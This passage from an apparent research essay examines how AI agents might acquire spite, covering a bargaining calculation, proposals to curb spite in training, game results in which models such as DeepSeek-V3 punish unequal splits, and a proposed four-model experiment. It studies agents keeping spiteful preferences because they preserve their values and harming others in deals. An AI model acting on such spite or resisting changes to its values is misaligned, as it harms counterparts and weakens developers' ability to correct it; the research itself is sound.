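Now suppose A subtracts half a unit of satisfaction for every unit that B has. Fighting is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to A, while an equal split is worth only 50 − 25 = 25, so A would rather fight than take half and will accept no less than about 53. If B is equally spiteful, it demands at least 33, and the range of possible deals shrinks from 40 units to about 13. Neither side knows exactly what the other will accept, so a narrower range makes it more likely that one of them demands too much and they fight.

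They focus on preferences because an agent will usually try to preserve what it values, so a spiteful preference might last longer than a habit. They suggest that developers select agents by their own scores instead of their rank, remove needless retaliation from human examples, and replace some zero-sum training games with tasks that teach the same skills.

They expect work on reducing spite to matter most when attempts to align an AI have failed, but they aren't confident that developers can make an AI less spiteful in that case. The motives a system picks up early in training may not survive, or may combine into a goal that nobody predicted. They think a system that seems less spiteful might also get worse deals from ruthless opponents, but they expect this effect to be small. Developers also still want AI systems to punish some bad behaviour, so they need a way to tell useful deterrence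 from a wish to harm.

#### What the games add

The game results bear mainly on the imitation route. Shapira and colleagues' base models tracked how people respond to earlier treatment, so models do seem to learn something about retaliation from human text. Assistant training may make this less visible without removing it. Shapira and colleagues argue that such training changes which patterns a model expresses, not which ones it has learned. However, their experiment measured only whether the models had learned when people retaliate, not whether the models value retaliation.

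DeepSeek-V3 readily punished a 16:14 split, which resembles the excessive punishment that Macé and colleagues describe under faulty generalisation, but it showed no sign of enjoying harm in general. Some researchers have reported low envy and high guilt in models, which would be mildly reassuring if the researchers' methods were sound.

Researchers have barely tested the commitment and competition routes in language models. They have told models in a prompt that they are competing, but this is very different from training them on thousands of contests in which only the winner survives. As developers train more models through interaction with other agents, these routes may become more relevant than imitation.

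Researchers could test imitation and competition as explanations by training four copies of one base model. They could train the first on bargaining records that include pointless retaliation, the second on the same records with the retaliation removed, the third to maximise its own score in a set of games, and the fourth to finish ahead of its opponents in those games. Each copy would then play a one-sided joy-of-destruction game, including a version in which destroying $5 of the other player's money costs the copy $5. If the copy trained on retaliation destroyed money only after an opponent had harmed it, it would have learned revenge but not a general taste for harm.
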